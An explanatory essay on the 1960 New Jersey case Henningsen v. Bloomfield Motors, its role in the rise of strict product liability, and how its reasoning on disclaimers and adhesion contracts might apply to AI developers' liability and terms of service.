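# Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors and the shift of product liability onto manufacturers

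## The crash, the contract and what the court decided

*Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* is a 1960 New Jersey Supreme Court decision on product liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth when it left the road and hit a wall. She had signed nothing, but her husband had signed a sales form that excluded nearly every claim against the car's maker, Chrysler, and its dealer, Bloomfield Motors. The court still held both firms liable. Feinman and Edwards (2013), in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc. (1960)*, call her case the catalyst for a fast and drastic change in the law of defective goods. Within five years, the California Supreme Court, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and the drafters of Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, had made that liability independent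 of the sales contract. People now cite this history in arguments over whether the developers of AI systems should be liable for the harm those systems cause.

### The law a buyer faced in 1955

Anyone hurt by a defective car in 1955 could sue on two main grounds, each with a weakness. A negligence claim required proof that the defendant had failed to take reasonable care. A claim for breach of warranty, a promise about the goods, required no such proof, but the buyer usually needed a contract with the firm he was suing.

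The leading negligence case also concerned a car. Buick had sold it to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of bad wood crumbled, and the car threw him out. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than its own customer if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that others will use it without further tests. This duty came from the law, not from a contract. MacPherson still had to show carelessness, and he could do so because there was evidence that Buick had not made a reasonable inspection, which would have exposed the bad wood.

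In the usual account, this is when negligence law stopped requiring privity, the direct contractual relationship once needed to sue on a contract or its warranties. Lahav (2023) disputes that account in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, finding that nineteenth-century American courts routinely ignored or rejected privity arguments in suits over injurious goods. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, also denies that any single decision defeated privity. Either way, by the 1950s a car maker was clearly liable to a buyer or family member injured by its negligence.

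Under warranty law, a seller or maker could give an express warranty, a stated promise such as to replace defective parts for 90 days. The Uniform Sales Act, a model statute that nearly every state had adopted, also added to an ordinary sale an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are reasonably fit for their ordinary use. If they were not, the seller owed damages, including damages for personal injury. This is a form of strict liability, because the buyer must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the seller was careless. The claim also required privity, a contract between the buyer and the party being sued. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) explains that the Act left this requirement in place and that New Jersey still applied it in 1952, even to food. A car buyer had a contract with the dealer but not with the manufacturer.

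The Act also let the parties vary or remove an implied warranty by express agreement, and sellers used that power to write disclaimers, which grant a narrow promise and exclude every other warranty or liability. A court could enforce a disclaimer even when the product was defective, as an Arkansas case shows. On May 9, 1955, the day the Henningsens took delivery of their Plymouth, a Dr. B. M. Gardner bought a new hay baler that would not tie its bales. The printed contract promised him replacement parts for six months in place of all other warranties. Robinson (1958), writing for the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Moss v. Gardner*, found ample evidence that the machine was defective and doubted that such forms were good for business. He still enforced the disclaimer, calling its language "too clear to admit of doubt", and Gardner had to pay. Odgers (1961), in *Sales*, a *Michigan Law Review*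 note on the Henningsen decision, pointed out that New Jersey's own courts had upheld disclaimers in the 1930s in suits against Von Lengerke Buick and Dodge Brothers.

### Ten days with a new Plymouth

Justice Francis (1960) sets out the facts in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, his opinion for a unanimous court of six. Claus and Helen Henningsen visited Bloomfield Motors on May 7, 1955. They were also considering a Ford or a Chevrolet, but a Plymouth appealed to them, and Claus bought it as a Mother's Day gift for Helen. He alone signed the purchase order. The dealer delivered the car on May 9. Chrysler had given the dealer a list of 66 items to check, test or adjust before delivery, none of which involved taking the car apart. At trial, the dealer could show only that its staff had probably followed the list.

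The car gave no trouble for ten days. On May 19, when it had 468 miles on it, Mrs. Henningsen was driving back from Asbury Park at 20–22 miles per hour on a smooth road. She heard a loud noise from under the hood and felt something crack. The steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car swung right and crashed into a highway sign and a brick wall. A bus driver coming the other way saw it turn at 90 degrees. No other vehicle was involved.

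The crash damaged the front end so badly that nobody could tell which part of the steering had failed, or whether any part had been defective beforehand. The insurance company's inspector, who had 11 years' experience with damaged cars, gave his opinion that something between the steering wheel and the front wheels must have dropped off or broken loose. The trial judge thought the evidence was too weak to support the negligence claim and dismissed it. He sent the case to the jury only on the implied warranty of merchantability, and the jury found against both Chrysler and the dealer.

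The defence rested on one printed sheet. Most of the front was in easy-to-read 12-point type, but two short paragraphs above the signature line were in what looked like six-point script, closely spaced. In them the buyer declared that he had read the back and agreed to it. The back held 65 lines in ten paragraphs without individual headings. The warranty was in the seventh, about two-thirds of the way down. Chrysler promised to make good, at its factory, any part that its own examination satisfied it was defective. The buyer had to return the part, carriage prepaid, within 90 days of delivery or before the car had gone 4,000 miles, whichever came first. Chrysler's promise replaced all other warranties and liabilities. Claus Henningsen had not read it, and nobody had pointed it out to him.

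The remedy was nearly worthless for this crash. The couple could not mail back a part that no one could identify, and even if they had, they would have received a new part and nothing for her injuries. Francis also pointed out that a car can fail because the factory assembled good parts badly, in which case there is no defective part to return.

### A warranty without a contract

Chrysler first argued that it had sold the car only to Bloomfield Motors. It said that any implied warranty applied only to that sale and that it had no privity with either of the Henningsens.

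Francis replied that privity made sense when maker and buyer often met face to face, on equal terms, over simple goods that the buyer could inspect. But a car maker in the 1950s sold through dealers, created demand by advertising to the public and expected whole families to use what it built. The ordinary driver could not judge a steering mechanism and had to trust the firm that controlled its construction. Francis also argued that, without the privity rule, losses from defective goods fall on those who can either control the danger or distribute the loss fairly. Scholars call this reasoning enterprise liability, the theory that businesses should bear the losses their products cause because they can prevent them or spread the cost.

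Francis had precedents, though not from a majority of states. Odgers counted seventeen jurisdictions whose courts had dropped the privity requirement for food and drink, and five more that had reached the same result by statute. There were fewer such decisions outside food, and Odgers dated the real break to a 1958 Michigan case about cinder blocks. Francis saw "no rational doctrinal basis" for distinguishing a fly in a bottled drink from a defective car, which is, if anything, more dangerous. The court therefore held that when a manufacturer puts a new car on the market and promotes it to the public, an implied warranty that the car is reasonably fit for use goes with it to the final buyer, whether or not the dealer was Chrysler's agent.

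The weakest part of this argument is Francis's claim that manufacturers set up networks of independent dealers to escape their warranty obligations. He referred to the decisions of various courts but named none. The holding does not depend on this claim, because a buyer whose only contract is with the dealer would be just as unprotected if dealerships had grown up for innocent reasons.

### Why the disclaimer failed

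The Henningsens could not rely on an implied warranty if the form had validly excluded it. Francis started from the ordinary rule that, absent fraud, people who sign a contract without reading it are bound by it, and he accepted that the Sales Act let parties vary their warranties. But he questioned whether this sale involved the kind of bargain those rules assume.

Here Francis drew on Friedrich Kessler, a law professor who in 1943 had written about contracts of adhesion, standard forms that one side writes and the other must take or leave. In the passage Francis quoted, Kessler observed that the weaker party often cannot shop around, either because the form's author has a monopoly or because all its competitors use the same clauses. Pushaw (2025) writes in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* that the court relied heavily on Kessler, but the opinion quotes him once,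 among several other scholars. Still, his point about competitors using the same clauses described the car industry almost exactly.

Chrysler's warranty was the uniform warranty of the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The members included General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, which together accounted for 93.5% of passenger-car production in 1958, and the smaller makers, which accounted for the rest. Dealers had no authority to change the wording. If the Henningsens had chosen the Ford or the Chevrolet instead, they would presumably have found the same clause on the back of that order form.

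The lack of competition on warranties mattered more to the argument than the production figure people remember. That figure would not have been enough alone, since three big firms can compete fiercely. But a buyer could not get better protection by going to another manufacturer, and Francis inferred that manufacturers therefore felt less pressure to build carefully. His evidence shows that the terms were uniform, but not how many buyers would have paid more for better ones.

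Francis still had to deal with the statute, which he read as allowing only exclusions freely agreed between parties of relatively equal bargaining strength. The court held Chrysler's disclaimer "so inimical to the public good" that it was invalid. The sentence in the Uniform Sales Act that Robinson had enforced against the hay baler's owner contains no such condition. Drake accuses the New Jersey court of sidestepping its legislature's express intent, and the charge has some force because the judges added the condition themselves. Francis argued that the legislature had also created the implied warranty, and that if an entire industry opted out, it would frustrate the protection lawmakers had provided.

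The case is often misread as one about fine print. The legal publisher Justia, for example, writes in its summary that courts will recognise a disclaimer only if consumers know of it or if it is clear and explicit. The mistake is understandable, because Francis spent pages on typefaces and on older cases in which a seller had failed to draw the buyer's attention to a term. He also doubted that a layman who read the clause would realise he was giving up claims for personal injury, since it mentioned only the replacement of parts.

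But the disclaimer would have been void even in larger type. The trial judge had told the jurors, in effect, to consider whether the sellers had "fairly procured" it. According to Francis, this instruction treated Chrysler better than the law required, because the disclaimer was void as a matter of law, which left the jury nothing to decide about it. Within a year, Odgers wrote that the discussion of notice lent "unneeded weight" to a result that followed from the buyer's lack of contractual freedom. The court tied its ruling to the facts of the car industry and did not abolish disclaimers in general. Odgers thought they were still justified where the parties negotiate individually or the buyer can choose among different warranties from different sellers.

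The dealer lost on the same reasoning, although it had no more say over the industry's form than its customers had. Bloomfield Motors had a contract with Claus Henningsen, so the Sales Act's implied warranty applied directly to that sale. Its disclaimer was even weaker than Chrysler's, because the text limiting the dealer's own liability was in a certificate that came with the car, two days after he signed. Francis acknowledged the complaint that this is harsh on retailers, who have little opportunity to inspect what they sell. Quoting a New York food case, he treated the burden as a hazard of the business and noted that a dealer can bring the manufacturer into the suit. Pushaw mentions only the dealer as liable in his short summary, but the verdict against Chrysler also stood.

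### Proof without the broken part

Both defendants also argued that nobody had proved a defect. Francis thought a jury could infer one from the circumstances. The car was new and had run normally for ten days, its driver was doing nothing unusual on a smooth road, and no outside cause was apparent when the steering failed. He conceded that the inspector's opinion deserved little weight, but left the jury to evaluate it. He compared the case to a Pennsylvania one, *Knapp v. Willys-Ardmore* (1953), in which a car that had been driven 107 miles veered into a telephone pole. The owners in that case had better evidence, because an inspection after the collision found a disconnected tie rod in the steering.

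The ruined steering gear shows why the choice of legal theory mattered. To win in negligence, Mrs. Henningsen had to connect the failure to carelessness by Chrysler or the dealer, such as leaving a bolt loose or skipping an inspection. MacPherson could point to bad wood and to a test that would have revealed it, but Mrs. Henningsen could not name the part that failed, so she could not say which test should have caught the fault. In warranty, she needed only evidence that the car was unfit for ordinary driving when the dealer handed it over and that this caused the crash. How the fault got there was irrelevant, and proof that Chrysler had taken every possible care would have been no defence.

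A different trial judge might still have let her negligence claim go forward. Francis cited New Jersey decisions that allowed plaintiffs to prove negligence by circumstantial evidence, including one about power brakes that failed on a car driven only 50 miles. The Henningsens cross-appealed the dismissal of that claim, but the court expressed no opinion on it because they had already won on warranty.

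### Who could sue

Another objection applied only to Helen Henningsen. Even if Chrysler's warranty reached the final buyer, that buyer was her husband. Francis agreed that she was not a party to the contract but held that this did not matter, because anyone who makes or sells a car must expect people other than the purchaser to use it. He relied on *Faber v. Creswick*, a recent decision in which the same court had let a tenant's wife, who was not a party to the lease, recover for her injuries after the landlord broke his promise about repairs.

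The court then held that the implied warranty on a car extends to the purchaser, members of his family, and others who occupy or use the car with his consent. Mrs. Henningsen could therefore recover whether or not her husband had told the dealer that the car was a gift. He also recovered for the car, her medical expenses and the loss of her society and services. Older New Jersey decisions, going back to a 1908 case about canned ham, were no longer law where they conflicted with the ruling.

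The rule as the court stated it did not cover bystanders. Francis noted that Fowler Harper and Fleming James, in their treatise on torts, wanted the warranty to protect them, while the proposed Uniform Commercial Code extended it only to the buyer's household and guests. He declined to set an outer limit because Mrs. Henningsen's case did not require one. He also refused to consider Chrysler's argument that the couple had failed to give reasonable notice of the breach, which its lawyers first raised in a letter after oral argument. A manufacturer that pleaded this defense in time could still try it, because the liability was for breach of warranty and sales law still applied.

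## From warranty to strict liability, and what historians dispute

The Henningsens won under sales law, so its notice rule and many disclaimers could still defeat later victims' claims. The alternative was tort, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes duties whether or not the parties have a contract. A California judge had proposed using tort sixteen years earlier.

### From a broken bottle to Section 402A

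Gladys Escola, a waitress, was filling a refrigerator when a bottle of Coca-Cola broke in her hand. She sued the bottler, and the case reached the Supreme Court of California as *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Another employee had thrown the pieces away, and she could not name anything the bottler had done wrong. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence when the defendant controlled what caused the harm and such accidents are rare without carelessness. The majority accepted the inference. An engineer for the bottles' manufacturer had testified that the standard tests were "pretty near" infallible, so the judges reasoned that proper checks would have caught a bad bottle.

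Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he wanted the court to stop requiring negligence. He proposed "absolute liability" for a manufacturer that markets an article, knowing that nobody will inspect it, if a defect in it injures someone. He argued that the manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost among its customers, whereas one injury may ruin the victim. He also noted that the jury could find against the bottler even though it had shown that it took considerable precautions. He thought this was already close to liability without negligence, and that judges should impose such liability openly. Under his proposal, the product still had to be in normal and proper use, and the victim had to trace the injury to its condition when it reached the market. No other judge joined him, so after *Escola*, Californians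 still had to establish negligence, if only by inference, or sue in warranty, where a disclaimer could defeat them.

William Prosser, the leading torts scholar of his generation, took up the cause in "The Assault Upon the Citadel", a 1960 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the citadel being privity. According to Pushaw, Prosser argued that manufacturers should be strictly liable to consumers and predicted that courts would come to agree, although Traynor was the only judge who had endorsed the idea so far. The New Jersey court, working independently, issued *Henningsen* at almost the same time, which made him look prescient. Buyers and users of new cars in New Jersey could now hold the manufacturer liable without privity or proof of carelessness, and the industry's disclaimer no longer worked.

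Traynor won over the whole Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Like the Plymouth, it was a present, so the injured person was not the buyer. He was turning a chalice on the lathe when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws, which let the machine work loose under normal vibration. A jury awarded him $65,000, and the manufacturer appealed, arguing that he had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give notice of a breach of warranty. Chrysler's lawyers had tried the same defence in *Henningsen* but raised it too late.

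Traynor held that the notice rule did not protect a manufacturer from a consumer with whom it had never dealt. That was enough to decide the appeal, but he also restated his 1944 proposal almost word for word, replacing "absolute liability" with "strictly liable in tort". Greenman only had to show that a defect he did not know about had injured him while he used the tool as intended. He did not need a contract, proof of negligence, prompt notice or reliance on the sales brochure. Traynor cited *Henningsen* among the cases in which judges had refused to let manufacturers define their own responsibility. He reasoned that if a firm could not limit the liability by agreement, the liability had not come from an agreement.

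A year later he applied this to a disclaimer much like Chrysler's. In the Supreme Court of California's *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), a Ford about six weeks old had swerved off a freeway into a light post, injuring Chester Vandermark and his sister. As in *Henningsen*, the crash had destroyed evidence, here of how a brake cylinder had been installed and adjusted. The dealer's contract offered only replacement parts, with the same limits of 90 days and 4,000 miles. Francis had needed many pages to void such a clause, but Traynor called the dealer's restriction "immaterial" because the liability was in tort. He also held that Ford could not escape liability by blaming the dealers who made the final adjustments. The dealer was strictly liable too, even though the jury had cleared it of negligence, since it might be the only firm a victim could reach. An injured buyer therefore no longer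 had to prove at which stage before delivery the defect had arisen.

Also in 1964, the American Law Institute, the body of lawyers, judges and professors that publishes the Restatements, approved Section 402A, drafted under Prosser's direction. The section makes a business liable for physical harm to a user or consumer if it sells "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The victim need not have a contract with the seller, and the seller is liable even if it took "all possible care". Under an official comment, quoted by the online course provider Sophia, no disclaimer affects the consumer's claim and the consumer need not give notice. Odgers had defended disclaimers between parties who really bargain, and part of that position survived in California. Open Textbooks' *Disclaimers* (2016) describes decisions there that let businesses of roughly equal strength contract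 out of strict liability.

### What tort added

A Restatement binds nobody until a court or legislature adopts it. According to Pushaw, fourteen states adopted Section 402A's rule within three years and about forty within a decade. Judges had been much slower to follow *Henningsen* on disclaimers. Philo (1965), a Detroit injury lawyer, called it the leading case in the guide *Automobile Products Liability Litigation* but discussed only two others like it, from Tennessee and Iowa. Decisions that enforced car warranties as written were "legion", and some of the judges who saw the unfairness thought that only a legislature could correct it. A victim who sued in warranty would have had to win the argument over disclaimers in state after state, whereas the issue did not arise in tort.

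New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), an official history, describes how the state's supreme court, in *Santor v. A & M Karagheusian* (1965), recast the *Henningsen* warranty as strict liability and applied it to a defective carpet that had injured nobody. In the same year the court extended the theory to houses and leased vehicles. Pushaw, however, cites work by Kyle Graham on five states that reached a similar result by loosening their warranty rules, without ever adopting strict liability in tort.

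The change most helped people who had no part in the sale, whose warranty claims would have been awkward because nobody had promised them anything. Francis had left open whether bystanders could recover. Section 402A took no position on them either, noting that no court had yet applied strict liability in their favour. Courts in Michigan and Connecticut then did so, and the Supreme Court of California followed in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). Sandra Elmore's new Rambler had begun throwing sparks from underneath, swung across the road and hit a car carrying Anna May Waters. The evidence suggested that the drive shaft had come loose. Justice Peters held that Waters's side could sue both manufacturer and dealer. He thought that bystanders, if anything, deserved more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car or choose a reputable make.

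### Designs, warnings and the 1998 Restatement

Strict liability is easiest to apply to a manufacturing defect, because a court can compare the faulty item with the maker's own design. That comparison doesn't help when the alleged defect is in the design itself. Philo reported that by June 1965 General Motors faced at least 160 major lawsuits over the rear suspension of its 1960–63 Corvairs, and even a Corvair built exactly to plan had that suspension. When courts extended Section 402A to designs in the late 1960s, some asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others weighed its risks against its usefulness. In the 1970s many courts also made sellers strictly liable for inadequate warnings.

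New Jersey went furthest in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), which held asbestos makers liable even for dangers that nobody could have known about at the time. The court soon reconsidered, and in 1987 the state legislature passed a statute that courts read as limiting further expansion of liability. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, but a claimant alleging a design defect must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is close to negligence because it depends on what a careful designer would have done. Strict liability would still apply in a case like Helen Henningsen's if a flaw in that one Plymouth caused the crash.

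Whether it was a retreat depends on what the drafters of Section 402A meant. In a 1989 article, the law professor George Priest argued that they had only manufacturing defects in mind. Of the 54 example cases in their comments, 51 concerned such defects, mostly in food or in products for intimate bodily use. Michael Green replied that the examples simply reflect the cases that existed before 1964. Pushaw sides with Priest, though he concedes that nobody can settle the point and that the drafters seem to have given it little thought. He also counts *Greenman* as a manufacturing-defect case, which seems inconsistent with the opinion. Traynor wrote of a defect "in design and manufacture", and the experts had criticised the way the machine was fastened together, presumably a feature of every Shopsmith of that model. One of the main precedents for Section 402A therefore already involved a design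 defect, though no judge remarked on it.

### How much did one case cause?

Judges cited *Henningsen* often. *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry* (1968) reports that by February 1967 the case's entries took up 26 column inches in Shepard's Citations, an index of later references to each case. But heavy citation does not show that courts would have ruled differently without *Henningsen*.

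In his 1985 article, "The Invention of Enterprise Liability", Priest attributed modern product law mainly to professors. Keating (2017) writes in *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* that the debate over Priest's article still frames the prevailing view of how that law arose. Priest focused on three men. Fleming James argued from the 1930s that accident losses should fall on firms able to spread them. Kessler objected on moral grounds that large firms dictate their contracts, and Prosser turned both ideas into a rule that courts could apply. Priest found that almost every scholar in the field accepted enterprise liability by the mid-1950s.

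He then read the forty cases that Prosser had cited as proof that courts were already adopting strict liability. Only three clearly endorsed it (*Henningsen*, *Greenman* and a 1963 New York decision), and five more possibly did. In the remaining 32, judges had merely relaxed privity and allowed recovery for negligence or breach of an implied warranty. The sorting must have involved some judgement, because *Henningsen* was itself an implied-warranty case. He presumably set it apart because the court voided the disclaimer.

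If Priest is right, *Henningsen* was valuable to Prosser because he had little else to cite, but the judges were acting on ideas that scholars had already worked out. On this account, state courts then followed the American Law Institute because of its standing, regardless of the quality of the precedents. The drafting history also suggests that the case played a modest role. In 1961 and 1962, after *Henningsen*, the drafts of Section 402A still covered only food and products for intimate bodily use. The version that covered any product came after *Greenman*, which therefore seems the more direct cause, with *Henningsen* contributing partly through its influence on *Greenman*.

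Other historians look for causes outside the law schools. Gary Schwartz, David Owen and Kyle Graham point to the New Deal, post-war sympathy for consumers and the liberalism of the 1960s. On their account, *Henningsen* was one result of these broader changes, and another court would probably have decided a similar case before long. Pushaw objects that slow trends cannot explain a sudden change, and asks why courts did not adopt strict liability in 1938 or 1952. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Priest's account, because the scholars he credits had reached agreement by the mid-1950s, about a decade before most states moved. Both explanations need an event that set off the change, and the timing of Section 402A fits better than that of *Henningsen*.

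Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey credit practising lawyers with the change. The plaintiffs' bar had a national association from 1946, and in the 1960s it ran an exchange where members pooled information on product cases, which could pay very well. In Rubin and Bailey's account, a ruling like *Henningsen* mattered because organised lawyers could exploit it. Drake denies that there was a concerted campaign like the NAACP's against segregation. He attributes the change to judges and academics who had absorbed Progressive politics as law students in the 1920s, and his history treats *Henningsen* as the start of the revolution in the East. He gives the case more weight than Priest does because he sees it as a deliberate act of reform. Drake (2011), in *Tort Reform*, also quotes the legal scholar Roscoe Pound arguing as early as 1914 that businesses could best bear such losses even when nobody was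 at fault, and Traynor cited Pound in *Escola*.

Lahav challenges the starting point that most of these accounts share. In her survey of reported state cases from 1850 to 1916, courts rejected privity substantially more often than they applied it. She traces the opposite impression to early twentieth-century scholars, and Prosser repeated it in his 1960 article. She warns against the kind of story told in the New Jersey courts' history, in which "buyer beware" ruled until 1960 and *Henningsen* "changed the universe". Her evidence concerns negligence, however, so *Henningsen* still deserves credit for a smaller achievement, allowing recovery without proof of carelessness.

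Pushaw's 2025 essay defends Priest, whom he calls a friend and mentor of forty years. His best argument is the speed of the change after 1964. He is less convincing when he treats the rival explanations as refuted, because several of them are compatible with Priest's. Pushaw himself says that the research on lawyers complements Priest's explanation, and he accepts that courts adjusted the old rules case by case until 1964.

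Drake's view that the judges were making policy bears on a dispute in legal philosophy. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Ronald Dworkin attacked the idea that law consists only of rules and that judges use their own discretion once the rules run out. No established rule entitled Francis to void Chrysler's disclaimer, yet he did not write as if he were free to choose. He weighed freedom of contract against other standards, which Dworkin called principles, such as the refusal of courts to serve as instruments of injustice. A valid rule settles any case it covers, while a principle has weight and can lose to a stronger one. If principles are part of the law, Francis was applying law. H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's main target, answered in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published posthumously in 1994. He admitted that he had neglected principles, but he thought they differ from rules only in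 degree and that judges still make law when existing standards leave a case open. The hay-baler decision gives Hart some support, because Robinson had the same statutory sentence and much the same principles available but enforced the disclaimer. Dworkin could reply that Robinson weighed the principles wrongly.

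## The case for holding AI developers liable as manufacturers

Supporters of wider AI liability want courts to treat AI developers much as Francis treated Chrysler. He relied on four facts about the car market: the buyer could not judge the steering, the maker controlled and advertised the car, every maker offered the same terms, and people who had signed nothing would ride in the car. AI is similar in all four respects, though more closely in some than in others.

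### Chrysler's position and a developer's

The analogy between AI and cars is closest in how hard it is for a buyer to inspect the product. A careful buyer in 1955 could at least have paid a mechanic to inspect the car. A chatbot subscriber never receives the model and would learn little from it anyway, because its behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of numbers that no layman can interpret. The developer cannot fully explain that behaviour either, which weakens the argument that it can control the danger. But Francis also argued that a manufacturer can spread the loss, which a developer can do without understanding what went wrong.

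Many developers have more control over their products than Chrysler did. Chrysler could not change the Plymouth after Bloomfield Motors had handed it over, whereas a firm that runs a model on its own servers can watch for trouble and change the model quickly. In *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022), Peck writes that an internet-connected product "never actually leaves its maker's remote but ever-present hands". Developers do not have this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. As for promotion, Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, accuse AI firms of releasing unfinished products so that consumers will help refine them, and say that some firms may be exaggerating what their products can do.

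AI can also injure people who never agreed to use it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a motorcyclist's suit against General Motors after a self-driving test car struck him. *Henningsen* would not have helped him, because its rule did not cover bystanders. He would have needed a later decision such as *Elmore*.

The comparison is weakest for the dealer. Bloomfield Motors passed on the car much as Chrysler had built it, but a deployer, the firm or person that puts an AI system to use, may retrain the model or build another product around it. In response, Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case about turbines to which someone else later added asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn. Sharkey compares the turbine to an image generator and the asbestos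 to abusive images that users add through further training. As Peck describes the case, however, the duty applied because the product required a part that the manufacturer knew was likely to make it dangerous. No image generator requires abusive images, so the case supports her less than she suggests. Her argument is stronger when she treats a model as a component, because California's highest court has held that suppliers of defective components can be strictly liable too.

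### A history that leaves *Henningsen* out

Sharkey also makes the historical argument that judges adapted the law each time a new technology exposed the public to new dangers. In her account, the car led to *MacPherson*, and mass production led to Traynor's opinion in *Escola* and then to Section 402A. She expects the law to adapt to AI in the same way.

She does not mention *Henningsen*, and neither do several others who recount this history. Peck's short account goes from *MacPherson* to *Escola*, *Greenman* and Section 402A. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, relies on *MacPherson*, *Escola* and Section 402A. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, bases the case for strict liability on *Escola*, *Greenman* and Section 402A. Legal writing on driverless cars does mention *Henningsen* as a landmark that arose from a car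 accident, but it covers the crash and the verdict rather than the ruling on the disclaimer.

The omission is easy to explain, because Section 402A made disclaimers irrelevant to product claims in tort. But it weakens the argument somewhat, because contracts still govern most software. Rustad describes how software companies use licences to disclaim all meaningful warranties and cap damages, and how courts generally enforce those limits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, part of Dean Ball's case for negotiated contracts, likewise describes firms as still offering software "as-is". If a judge thought contract law applied to an AI system, *MacPherson* would offer no guidance on disclaimers, but *Henningsen* would, because the court there worked within sales law and still refused to enforce one.

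Technology also explains less than this history suggests. Pushaw's question about why courts did not adopt strict liability in 1938 or 1952 applies here too, because by then Americans had been driving mass-produced cars for decades. Gifford gives a more careful account, in which four features of a technology affect the law: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard it is to prove liability, and how useful it is. Usefulness can reduce liability. He argues that nineteenth-century courts replaced an older strict liability with negligence partly because they valued railways and other new machines. For driverless cars, he predicts something like workers' compensation, in which victims need not prove who was at fault. Such schemes usually limit damages, so the same history can lead to a result quite unlike the verdict against Chrysler.

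Apart from the historical argument, Sharkey thinks liability could give AI developers a reason to keep looking for harms and to disclose what they find while regulators still know too little to write good rules. The threat of lawsuits already does this for drug companies, which learn of some side effects only after many people have taken a drug. Eventually she wants AI liability to operate alongside safety review before release, as liability does for drugs.

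### Terms of service as the new order form

Fortnow and Kim come closest to addressing the part of *Henningsen* that these histories omit. They argue that until AI has its own regulations, courts should not enforce standard terms that displace the ordinary law of sales and torts. They cite Kessler's 1943 article on contracts of adhesion, which Francis quoted, but do not cite Francis's opinion.

Their main example is OpenAI's terms as of August 2023. The company supplied its services "as is" and excluded all warranties except where the law forbade this. It limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, however serious the harm, and someone who had paid nothing at most $100. The terms also sent disputes to arbitration and ruled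 out class actions unless the customer completed an opt-out form within thirty days.

Fortnow and Kim found similar terms elsewhere. Amazon limited its liability for devices that run its Alexa assistant to $50 or the price of the device, and Google's general terms set the limit at $200 or the fees paid, again whichever was greater. Reworked, a site about workplace technology, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its output and typically caps damages at a year's fees. A customer who goes to a competitor therefore finds much the same terms, as car buyers did in 1955, and this was the similarity that mattered most to Francis. But the car makers used a single text from their trade association, while AI firms write their own, and a court would want evidence that consumers could not get better terms from another firm.

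Francis's complaints about small type would not help an AI customer much. OpenAI printed its disclaimer in bold capitals, and the Uniform Commercial Code, which replaced the Uniform Sales Act, generally lets a seller exclude the implied warranty of merchantability in wording that a reasonable person would notice. Fortnow and Kim reply that people rarely read terms they must click or scroll to see, citing a study in which more than 95 percent of participants failed to read a contract. They would stop treating terms of service as contracts and enforce only the parts that define the licence and its permitted uses. That goes much further than Francis did when he struck down one industry's disclaimer. A court could likewise strike down a consumer chatbot's disclaimer without abolishing every other term.

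A warranty claim would also raise the question of whether the developer had sold goods, which the Henningsens never had to address. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that AI that does not work breaches the implied warranty of merchantability, but an online chatbot may be a service, to which that warranty does not directly apply. Fortnow and Kim point out that courts sometimes apply sales law by analogy. New Jersey's courts have also been willing to find warranties in transactions that mix goods and services. In 1969 the state's supreme court found that an implied warranty covered a product that a hairdresser had used to give a permanent wave.

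A tort claim would avoid most of these problems. Someone who never accepted the terms is not bound by them, and even a subscriber could argue that the $240 cap does not limit strict liability, just as Traynor held that Ford's dealer could not rely on its 90-day clause. But strict liability under Section 402A covers only products.

### Is an AI system a product?

Courts have usually treated products as physical things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claims against the publisher. The court accepted that the book's paper and print might be a product but held that its ideas were not. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Sharkey notes that an AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom,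 and she doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's output is more like a chart or a book.

She would ask instead whether a system is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm. ChatGPT is a product under that test because every customer uses the same underlying code. A system that a developer adapts to one law firm's past work may be closer to a service. She finds some support in a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a pedestrian blamed his injuries on an app that required drivers to look away from the road. The court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the danger.

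Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A California state court refused to treat them as products, partly because users' experiences of them differ. A federal court in California considered each disputed feature separately, asking whether it was more like a physical product or like ideas and expression. In *Are Apps Products?*, Sanchez (2025) favours extending the federal court's approach, under which tools such as parental controls and age checks can count as products even if posts do not.

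The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A fourteen-year-old boy had long conversations with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. He told a chatbot about his depression and suicidal thoughts, and it did not direct him to help. He died by suicide soon afterwards, and his mother sued. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, including claims against Google. The court found she had plausibly alleged that the app was a product, and did not accept that it was merely a service.

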